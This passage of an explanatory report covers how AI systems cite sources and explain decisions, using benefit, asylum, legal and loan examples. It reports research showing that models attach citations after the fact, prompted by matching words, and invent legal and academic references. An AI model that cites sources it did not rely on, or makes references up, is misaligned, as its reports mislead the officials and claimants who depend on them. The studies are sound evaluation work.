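A system can also select passages from its sources first and then write from them, as *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes. This method's citations were far shorter than those of other methods, and people needed almost 50% less time to check the facts. *ACL-Verbatim* forbids paraphrase altogether. In one version of its instructions, the system is told to quote the sentences that introduce and interpret a finding as well as the finding itself, which reduces the risk of a quotation that misleads out of context.

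For the mobility benefit, this is the best default of the methods so far. The official would see "walks to the shop" and "30 metres" side by side before reading any recommendation, and could compare a short list of quotations with a short file in a minute or two. The system can still fail to select the June report, and the recommendation will then be as wrong as before. But an official is more likely to notice a missing measurement in a list of evidence than in a fluent paragraph.

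### Finding the text that reproduces the answer

Quotations chosen in advance show what text the system gave the model to write from, but not how much of it the answer needed. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) test this directly in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* with BLIP, a method that works with any language model and needs no access to its internals. They developed it while helping journalists extract officers' names from police records, a project covering more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages.

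Given a question and a text, BLIP looks for a part of the text from which the model gives an answer with the same meaning as its answer from the full text. Lin and colleagues call this part a "verifiable provenance", a narrower use of "provenance" than a record of documents and versions. The part is minimal if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer.

Trying every combination of sentences is out of the question, since a text of n sentences has 2ⁿ of them. Removing one sentence at a time from the full text took over two hours on documents of about 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and cost more than 100 times as much as the original query. BLIP saves most of this work by proceeding in two phases:

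1. **Pruning.** BLIP divides the text into 20 equal blocks and ranks them by their similarity to the question and answer together. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the original answer comes back. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a binary search, which tests the midpoint of the remaining range and discards half the range each time.
2. **Refinement.** BLIP then works backwards through the surviving sentences. It removes the last one and asks the question again. If the answer holds, it tries removing the two before that, then four, doubling each time. When the answer changes, it restores the batch and goes back to single sentences. It repeats the whole pass until it can't remove anything more.

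The result is always minimal, and it always reproduces the answer because BLIP never accepts a deletion that fails the test. But it may not be the shortest text that reproduces the answer. If only the full text, sentence 1 alone, and sentences 1 to 3 together reproduce the answer, BLIP will stop at the three sentences, because removing any one of them breaks the answer. Lin and colleagues found that at least 96% of the tasks they checked had a structure that rules this out, although the same document may still contain a different, shorter passage that reproduces the answer. The guarantee also depends on judging whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. BLIP uses a language model for this, and such models were right about 94% of the time on a standard test.

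Across five sets of documents, the recommended version kept between 3% and 11% of the text. The search added 1.1 to 1.4 times the cost of the original query and took 4 to 10 seconds. When Lin and colleagues asked a model which sentences its answer came from, those sentences reproduced the answer in 53% to 74% of cases on average, depending on the model. They used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

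In a user study of BLIP, eight people checked answers drawn from police, legal, scientific and financial documents. They rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary vector search. They judged that BLIP gave the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the vector search. When given no passages, they typically ran two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches. Some of BLIP's passages were too short to follow, such as one that mentioned an "involved officer" without making clear whether he had used force. The study was too small to settle much, and it measured what participants thought of the passages, not whether they caught wrong answers.

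Lin and colleagues warn that a minimal text can be useless if the question involves an average or a negation. If someone asks for the average of the numbers 1 to 5, BLIP may return only the 3. It can also reproduce a correct answer from an irrelevant passage, for instance by taking a paper's publication year from an entry in its reference list. If the model's original answer is wrong, BLIP will still find text that reproduces it.

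This last limit is serious in the benefit case. If the model had both documents and recommended refusal, BLIP would delete the June report, because removing evidence against a refusal normally leaves the refusal in place. The official would then see only the January letter, with a guarantee attached. If the model recommends refusal whenever it sees no proof of entitlement, BLIP could even delete the entire file and still reproduce the answer. BLIP suits questions such as "what distance did the physiotherapist measure?", whose answers lie in particular sentences. Its output shouldn't be the only evidence an official sees for a refusal.

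### What to log

A useful log needs more than a list of retrieved documents. It should also include the search query, the passages returned, their ranks and the first few passages that ranked just below the cutoff. It should record the model version, the instructions and the exact text the model received, in order. The agency should also record the draft output, any quotations that failed the check, what appeared on the official's screen, which documents she opened and what she changed.

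The agency can use this log to find out where it lost the June report. If the report is absent from the searchable documents, the error was in scanning or filing. If the search ranked the report sixth but returned only five passages, the search needs improvement. If the model received the report, the log can't show whether the model used it. The log also contains medical records, so the agency has to limit who can read the log and how long it is kept.

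### Claims with no retrieved source

A language model can also make claims that appear in none of the documents in the file. It might add that people who can walk to a shop can generally walk 50 metres, a generalisation it could only have learned in training. Researchers have two main ways of tracing such a sentence.

One way to trace an output to its sources is to look for the same words in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The largest of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in those documents, and keeps the ones that are long or contain unusual words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents by relevance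 to the conversation. An alphabetical index of the training text lets it complete the most computationally intensive part of this process in about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

Liu and colleagues caution that the documents OLMoTrace finds are neither causes of the output nor evidence for it. The model may have learned the sentence from other texts that worded it differently, and the matching document may be wrong. The method also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, in tests on code with renamed variables, it was ineffective for passages longer than 15 tokens because each new name broke the match.

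The other approach is to estimate how much each training example influenced the output. The classical technique, influence functions, uses the model's gradients, which measure how small changes in its internal settings affect its errors. According to Liu and colleagues, this takes too much computation for trillions of tokens. *TRAK* (2023) describes a method meant for larger models. To test it, the researchers trained a language model further on a set of abstracts, picked out the facts it got right only afterwards, and checked whether the method could find the abstracts that stated them. The test is reasonable, but it assumes that the model learned each fact from a text that states it outright.

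Both approaches need the training data, which most commercial developers don't release. They are useful for studying models but of little use to the benefits agency. Even if the agency could trace the generalisation about shops to a particular web page, the page would contain nothing about this claimant. The agency should instead have the system delete or flag every factual claim that no passage in the file or the rulebook supports.

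### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

Between May and December 2024, the UK Home Office tested two language-model tools, one with references and one without, and its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the results. One tool summarises the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other uses official policy notes and information requests to answer caseworkers' questions about conditions in an applicant's country. Caseworkers still have to open the full document before they decide.

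Caseworkers with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. The policy search saved 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. These figures come from caseworkers' own logs, and the Home Office chose the participating units because they were available.

The summaries didn't cite the parts of the transcript they drew on, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. Of the 26 who answered the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Users of the policy search, which did give references, reported that it provided sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. The tools do different jobs, so the comparison doesn't isolate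 the effect of references, but the complaints about the summaries are specific enough to take seriously.

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. That is weak evidence that the summaries are safe, because caseworkers never saw the ones the specialists had rejected. The 23 minutes also cover only the caseworkers' reading, not the specialists' checks. Without those checks, about one summary in eleven would reach a caseworker with an error or a gap, and a gap is hard to spot when the summary doesn't cite the transcript.

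It is unclear how widely caseworkers now use the summaries. In *Saving time, risking lives*, for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, Alsherif (2026) said that the Home Office would roll them out that January and that caseworkers were already using the policy search. In an answer on 24 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a minister described both tools only as having been piloted and repeated the time savings from 2024.

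According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, both tools give the decision-maker new text instead of just organising the existing sources. References wouldn't fully answer that objection, but they would let a caseworker who doubts a sentence in the summary go straight to what the applicant said.

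## Checking that a citation supports the claim and was used to reach it

A reference lets someone check an output. A full check covers six things, and opening the link and finding the quoted words is only part of it. Software does some of these checks much better than others.

| Check | How a failure shows | Can software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the source is real | A search for the title or file number finds nothing, or finds a different document | Yes, almost completely |
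| Standing: the source is current and authoritative | The document is genuine, but a newer version has replaced it, a court has overturned it, or its author was in no position to know | Partly. Software can compare dates and versions, but a person has to judge authority |
| Support: the passage backs the claim | The passage makes a narrower claim, or a different one | Partly, with a substantial error rate |
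| Coverage: every claim that needs a source has one | A sentence that the decision depends on has no citation | Mostly, though someone has to decide which sentences need one |
| Completeness: no contrary evidence is missing | Nothing in the output looks wrong. The failure appears when someone reads the rest of the file | Partly. Software can look for contrary passages but can't guarantee that it has found them all |
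| Use: the model relied on the passage | Nothing in the output looks wrong. The failure appears when someone changes the documents and runs the system again | Yes, if the organisation can rerun the system, but the results need interpreting |

Suppose the recommendation in the benefit case says that the claimant's doctor reports she walks to the shop, cites the January letter, and then concludes that she can walk more than 50 metres. The letter exists and supports the statement about the shop, so the citation passes the checks for existence and support. The output fails on completeness because it leaves out the June report. A strict coverage check would also flag the conclusion, which has no source of its own, and the letter's standing is doubtful because it is five months older than the report and contains no measurement. An official who only clicks the link checks only existence and support,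 and so would miss these problems.

### Invented sources

If a system may cite only documents in the agency's own store, ordinary code can reject any identifier that isn't there, so its citations can always pass the existence check. Made-up citations are a risk when people ask a general chatbot for authorities and copy what it gives them. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

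Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving invented material of this kind. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025). The latest count is 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 23 November 2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

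With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so the figure of 2,334 leaves out filings that nobody caught. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that when the database held 2,203 cases, 933 of them (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. The existence check would catch none of those errors.

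The number of cases per quarter has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The counts could still rise if he finds decisions he has missed, so the decline may be smaller than it looks.

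Decision-makers make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes how the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a case away from a Mississippi judge in October 2026. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and the judge's temporary order cited a non-existent appeal decision, quoted invented legislative text and relied on statements from people who didn't exist. The judge called the errors clerical, but the appeals court found that an observer might question the fairness of the proceedings, and it also set aside the later injunction.

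An automated check can find invented references across a large number of scientific papers. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University compared the titles of 21.6 million references with digital identifiers against the titles registered in publication databases. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that the software flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts examined a random 400 of these and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. Since about one flag in seven is wrong, a person should check the reference before anyone accuses an author. The method also can't find invented references that have no identifier. The share of papers affected rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated that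 papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented ones.

The newest models may rarely invent references any more. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, reported by *Nature*, of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The analysis is not peer reviewed. Demir also cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models that found no consistent decline in invented references. Both findings can be right if the improvement is recent, since the latest model Demir names from that study is GPT-5.1. Invented references can keep appearing in print after the best models stop producing them, because many people use older models.

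### Genuine sources that no longer count

Software can check whether a cited case or rule is still in force, but this check can miss an outdated source that reaches the answer through a current one. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a Stanford study of legal research tools by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, describes an example. One tool linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. But the tool's answer relied on a passage in *Reynolds* describing an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overturned.

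A source also has to be authoritative on the particular question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether an authority supports a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the forum, the stage of the proceedings and the status of the source. A benefits agency should ask similar questions about evidence on a claimant. The claimant's condition may have changed since a doctor wrote a letter about it, and the doctor may have been repeating what the claimant said. The system can show the date and the author's profession beside each quotation, but the official has to decide how much weight to give the evidence.

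### Support in legal and medical tools

The Stanford study sorts correct answers by their sources. An answer is grounded if its key claims validly refer to relevant legal documents, ungrounded if those claims have no citation, and misgrounded if the cited source doesn't support them or doesn't apply. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents, a standard that a tool would also meet if it cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

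The test set had 202 questions, some of which contained a false premise. One asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and the LexisNexis tool named a real case by a different judge. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. The remaining answers were refusals or lacked sources. The tools probably failed more often on this test than they would on routine research, because it included trick questions.

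They are also old. In *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, Berman cautions that the study seems to have tested earlier versions of the products. He also reports that in April 2026 another federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, which was apparently used after August 2025. A single brief is enough to show that such errors still happen, but not to estimate how often. Lawyers who use the tools describe the same failure. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender recalls asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity and getting a plausible answer that cited a real case, but the case didn't contain what the tool claimed.

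In medicine, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, a program that splits a model's answer into statements and judges whether the cited pages support each one. Between 50% and 90% of the answers from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The figure for whole answers is so high partly because one unsupported statement fails the whole answer. If each of ten statements has a 95% chance of being supported, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are supported is only about 60%. Newer models copy text far more reliably, but Zhang and colleagues found that an exact quotation may still support only part of a claim.

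### Automating the support check

Developers often automate this check with natural language inference, in which a program classifies whether a passage implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The passage "walks to the shop" neither implies nor contradicts the claim "can walk more than 50 metres", because the shop may be closer than that. A program that treats shops as far away will wrongly classify the claim as implied.

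Demir tested how well current models recognise when no available source fits. American judges often follow a citation with a short summary of what the cited case decided, called its holding. Demir removed this summary from 5,314 passages from court opinions and asked models to pick the right holding from a list. For 1,670 of the passages, he replaced the correct holding in the list with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer. Six generative language models wrongly picked a holding for 38% to 86% of these passages.

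He also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option and don't write text. The most cautious one picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items where none was right. But it answered "none" in 26% of the items where the correct holding was present, while every generative model did so in fewer than 8%. Accepting the best generative model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations but left more items for a person to review.

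The generative models tested were mostly small, cheap ones running with little reasoning, so stronger models might do better. Identifying which holding a judge had in mind also differs somewhat from judging whether a passage supports a claim. Still, the results should worry anyone who plans to have one language model check another's citations unsupervised. The benefits agency should set the threshold to produce many flags, because an unnecessary flag takes up a few minutes of an official's time, while a missed error can leave a claimant without her income.

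### Precision and recall

Two measures summarise the results for support and coverage. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that are supported by their citations.

Suppose an output has 12 citations and 10 statements that need a source. A reviewer finds that 8 of the 10 statements are supported, so recall is 80%, and that 9 of the 12 citations support their claim, so precision is 75%. There are more supporting citations than supported statements because one statement has two good sources. If 3 of the 9 supporting citations fail a test of whether the model relied on them, then 6 of the 12 citations, or 50%, both support their claim and were used.

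Reporting only citation recall or only citation precision can be misleading. A system that attached every document in the file to every sentence could reach high recall with very low precision, while one that gave a single citation, for an easily supported fact, would have perfect precision and almost no recall.

Both measures also treat every claim as equally important. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues give the example of a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which were obvious from the question, and none to "three months", the only fact the user wanted. Those five citations could still score well on precision. An agency should therefore score the claims that decide a case separately from the rest.

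### Evidence that the output leaves out

Neither measure changes if the June report is missing. An output that cites the rulebook for the 50-metre test and the January letter for the walk to the shop can score 100% on both. A supplier's high scores are therefore no evidence that its system finds information that counts against its recommendations.

The agency has to test separately whether the system mentions conflicting evidence. One way is to collect past files in which two documents disagree about a point that decides the claim, run the system on them, and count how often the output mentions both documents. If it mentions both in 70 files out of 100, about three in ten claimants with conflicting evidence will face a recommendation that omits the conflict. Assembling the test files takes staff time because someone has to read the documents in full to find the conflicts. A search program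 could suggest candidates, but if it is the one the system uses, it will tend to miss the same documents.

In live cases, the system can search for evidence against its conclusion and also list the documents it retrieved but didn't cite. The June report would stand out on that list because it is a physiotherapist's assessment. If the file is only a few pages long, it is simpler and safer for the official to read all of it.

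### Testing whether the model used the source

Post-rationalization can produce the same text the model would have written after reading the document, so comparing the text with the source won't reveal it. In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues published an experiment designed to detect post-rationalization by changing the documents.

Researchers gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite sources, questions that people had typed into a search engine and five Wikipedia passages for each. They took a few words from an answer for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a passage that it hadn't cited for those words, and asked the question again. The added words gave no new information, so a model that cites passages for their content should not start citing this one.

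When Wallat and colleagues added the words to a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for a document the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for one it had cited for something else. These results show how easily matching words attract a citation. The researchers' conclusion that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful is too strong for ordinary output, because the 57% is the share of rigged tests in which the citation followed the added words. They call their evidence limited and ask for control experiments.

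### The reproduction with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan ran a control using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. They added to another passage four words from the model's own answer. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still among the passages it was given.

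The control is a second run with the same documents but without the added words. Subtracting the rate in this run from the rate in the first gives the share of citations that the added words caused:

effect = P(cites the passage, words added) − P(cites the passage, words not added)

How much this changes the estimate depends on which passage the researchers altered. If the model had retrieved the passage but not cited it, removing the four words restores the original input exactly. The model then repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage, so the control rate is zero and subtracting it leaves the estimate unchanged.

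The results are quite different for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the added words, the model cited these passages in 100% of cases, because the researchers had chosen them for being cited already. With the added words, it cited them somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. The added words therefore made these citations slightly less common, so the high rate does not by itself show rampant post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim in question, they still found a real effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

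The main test used passages that were retrieved but not cited. The citation followed the added words in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on the three Wikipedia-based datasets, and in 2.9% on the fourth, which uses ordinary web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the first three rates as roughly one in seven, although 9.1% is closer to one in eleven. Because the rate varies this much between datasets, a single figure can't describe a model, and an agency would have to measure the rate on its own documents.

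Different scoring probably explains part of the drop from 57%. Wallat and colleagues appear to have counted only cases where the original words reappeared in the new answer, 63% to 70% of the total, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. If the excluded cases count as failures to follow the added words, 57% becomes 36% to 40%. That is still more than twice the newer rate, and the remaining gap may come from the different model, the different instructions or the choice of words to add. The control doesn't explain the drop, since it subtracts nothing in the test that produced the 57% figure.

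Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None of the agents relied on its sources detectably more than the original model did. In eleven of twelve comparisons they were indistinguishable from the original, and in the other, one agent was 3 points worse. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points but could have missed a small one, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search. The result is still unsurprising, because the reward didn't depend on which passage the agents cited.

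Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of all these tests. They told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the words, so citing it could count as following instructions. They haven't checked by hand how often this reading fits. It seems to fit the Batman plot summary poorly, since the fragment there meant nothing without the question, but the one-in-seven figure may include some cases that a fair reader would excuse. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the model used a passage.

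### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small model. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them made a citation appear or disappear. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the decision to cite depended heavily on whether the model had matched the word "Uganda" in the question with the same word in the document. The internal values at the point where the model produced the answer itself were not among the strongest influences.

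This suggests that the model can produce the answer and the citation through partly separate processes, which would explain why four copied words can change the citation without changing the answer. The study covers one model and mainly simple questions with one-fact answers, so it gives a reason to test larger systems but doesn't show how they behave. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an agency that rents a commercial model won't have.

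Such an agency can still test whether the model used a document by editing it. Wallat and colleagues propose that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, a model that relied on it should change its statement or use other evidence. The benefits agency could change "walks to the shop" to "cannot leave the house" in a copy of the January letter and run the case again. If the system still recommends refusal and still cites the letter, the letter wasn't the basis for the refusal. The agency could also change 30 metres to 300 in the June report to see whether the model used that report, which it can't tell from the log of retrieved documents.

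Deleting a document is a less reliable test than altering it. If two letters report that the claimant walks long distances, the model may rely on both, so removing either one will leave the recommendation unchanged. The agency should also run each version several times, because many systems give slightly different answers to the same input.

### Does use matter if the source supports the claim?

In a single case, it usually doesn't matter whether the model used the source it cites. Suppose the system recommends paying a benefit and cites a physiotherapist's measurement. If the official has confirmed that the report is genuine and recent, that it gives a distance of 30 metres, and that nothing in the file contradicts it, then the claimant should be paid, whether the model read the report or guessed. The official's time is better spent looking for missing evidence than investigating what the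 model relied on.

When the law requires the actual reasons for a decision, a reviewer also needs to check that the cited source was used to reach it. A lender in the United States, for example, must state the factors it actually considered, and a citation that supports the decision but wasn't used to reach it doesn't meet that duty. This check also matters when there are signs of an improper cause, such as a pattern of refusals for one ethnic group, because a supporting document can hide that cause.

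A high precision score on past cases may not predict how a model will handle the next one. A model that answers from memory and then finds a matching document will score well as long as its memory agrees with the file. Suppose the government changes the walking test for a benefit from 50 metres to 20. The search retrieves the new rule, and the model cites it because it contains the right words, but still applies the old distance. A claimant who can walk 30 metres no longer qualifies, but the system recommends payment and cites the rule that excludes her. Last year's precision score could not have revealed this problem because the remembered rule and the retrieved rule were then the same.

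When new cases resemble those already checked, a large random sample of citations predicts the next one well enough without any theory of how the model works. If 980 of 1,000 supported their claims, the next probably will too. This no longer holds when the rules change, the supplier updates the model, or a claimant's circumstances are unusual, and people with unusual circumstances most need the system to read their file. An agency should therefore regularly check whether citations support their claims in a sample of real cases. Before launch and after every change to the rules or the model, it should also edit documents to test whether the model uses them.

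## Explaining a score computed from data fields

The bank in the loan case has no document to cite, but it can explain the refusal by fitting a simpler model that approximates the original for applicants like him, by working out how much each field contributed to his score, or by finding a change that would have got him the loan. Each approach only requires running the model on records the bank chooses, so it works even if nobody can follow the model's formula.

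The arithmetic is simpler if we reverse the score, so that it runs from 0 to 1 and a higher score counts against the applicant. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.50. The man owes €40,000, has missed four payments and scores 0.80. His income and time at his address match those of the applicants the bank compares him with, so only debts and missed payments can explain the difference between his score and theirs. For an applicant with four missed payments, the score is 0.30 for debts up to €10,000, rises steadily to 0.80 at €20,000, and stays at 0.80 for larger debts.

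### A simple model around one applicant

LIME, the method that Babic and colleagues criticise, works in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the man's record, with somewhat different debts and missed payments.
2. It runs the scoring model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies closest to the real record.
4. It fits a simple linear formula to the weighted scores. The coefficients are the explanation.

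Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, express this as a search for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the scoring model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is the number of fields that g uses. The first part penalises a formula that gets the model's scores wrong, and the second penalises one that is too complicated to read.

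The bank has to decide how close a copy must be to count, and its choice can change the explanation. If nearly all the weight goes to copies with debts between €35,000 and €45,000, the score doesn't change with debt across that range, and LIME gives debts a coefficient of about zero. The missed payments then look like the only reason for the refusal. If copies with debts of €15,000 also get substantial weight, debts become important in the explanation too. Each formula fits the model over the range it covers, but the man would learn very different things about his debts from the two.

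### Dividing the score among the fields

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the gap between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's score among the data fields. The bank starts with the reference record, swaps in the applicant's values one field at a time, and notes how much each swap changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order of the fields and averages the changes for each field. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for computing Shapley values.

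Suppose the reference is a typical approved applicant who owes €10,000, has missed one payment and scores 0.20. Changing only the debts to match the man's raises the score to 0.40. Changing only the missed payments raises it to 0.30, and changing both raises it to 0.80. If the debts change first, they add 0.20 and the missed payments then add 0.40. If the missed payments change first, they add 0.10 and the debts then add 0.50. Averaged over the two orders, debts add (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35 and missed payments add (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25, which together make up the full gap of 0.60 between 0.20 and 0.80.

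The general formula for the share of field j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of fields that doesn't include j. Here n is the number of fields, |S| is the number of fields in S, and v(S) is the score when the fields in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the fields in S come before j. When there are two fields, this share is always one half. The number of combinations doubles with each extra field, from 64 for six fields to more than a million for twenty, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

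Now suppose the bank compares the man with a different group of approved applicants, whose typical member owes €13,000 and has missed no payments.

| | First reference group | Second reference group |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| With the man's debts alone | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| With his missed payments alone | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| With both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of debts | 0.35 | 0.225 |
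| Share of missed payments | 0.25 | 0.475 |

The new comparison group changed the main reason, although the model and the man's record stayed the same. The second group has more debt and a cleaner payment history, so his missed payments stand out more. The choice of comparison group can also change the main reason when lenders compare points under Regulation B.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit data to measure how often the main reason for a refusal changes with the comparison group. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 random applicants who had only just passed, and then with the 50 from the same band whose records the model treated as most similar. The main reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. Because both groups had only just passed, a policy of comparing people with "applicants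 who only just passed" would not be specific enough to determine the main reason.

One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. This case was picked because the explanation changed so much with the comparison group. When the applicant was compared with the random group, delinquency contributed 1.87 to the gap in default risk, measured on a logarithmic scale, and credit use contributed −0.07. With the similar group, delinquency contributed 0.61 and credit use 1.14. Everyone in the similar group had also fallen behind on a payment, but they used only 27% of their limits on average.

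Swapping single fields can also create records that no real person could have. Credit use is the balance divided by the limit, so a record with one person's balance and another's credit use may contradict itself. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by swapping the balance, limit and credit use as a block. However, a high figure for the block doesn't show whether the balance or the limit is responsible, and a bank that must give specific reasons still has to find out.

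### Finding a change that reverses the refusal

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the bank searches for a record that resembles the man's but scores 0.50 or less, which would have got him the loan, and reports how the two records differ. He would have been approved with his four missed payments if he had owed €14,000 or less, or with his present debts if he had missed only one payment. Smaller changes to both fields might also have been enough.

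To pick the closest of these records, the bank needs a measure of distance, but there is no natural way to compare €26,000 of debt with three missed payments. It also has to decide which changes to allow. Ruling out changes to the past makes sense if the explanation is meant as advice, because the man can't undo a missed payment. It makes less sense if he wants to contest the decision and needs to know whether a disputed payment led the bank to refuse the loan.

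Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 fields. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant with one model and tested them on another that had reached the same decision, fewer than half changed the second model's decision. An applicant who follows a counterfactual's advice could therefore still be refused if the bank has replaced its model by the time he reapplies.

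Still, anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual, which is an advantage over the other methods. If the man's record with debts of €14,000 scores 0.50, the statement about his debts is true of that model. This check doesn't explain why the bank chose to tell him that counterfactual and not another.

### Why the methods disagree

On the same record, LIME with a narrow range would point to the missed payments, while Shapley values with the first reference group would rank debts first. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they often ran into such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

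Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the fields in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, possibly because it has 20 fields and COMPAS has only seven. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images.

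In a separate study, they showed about two dozen researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. This suggests that few of them have a sound way to resolve such conflicts. The study is weak evidence of how often people face them, because it used pairs chosen to show various levels of agreement.

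*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that its developer can control how much the explanation methods disagree. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks, which is sensible because two methods can agree and both be misleading. This training also changes the model, so a bank can't use the resulting agreement to decide which explanation of its existing model to trust.

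Testing explanations against the model doesn't settle the matter either. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the tests come from work on text, where researchers delete words, but the conflict is easy to see with data fields.

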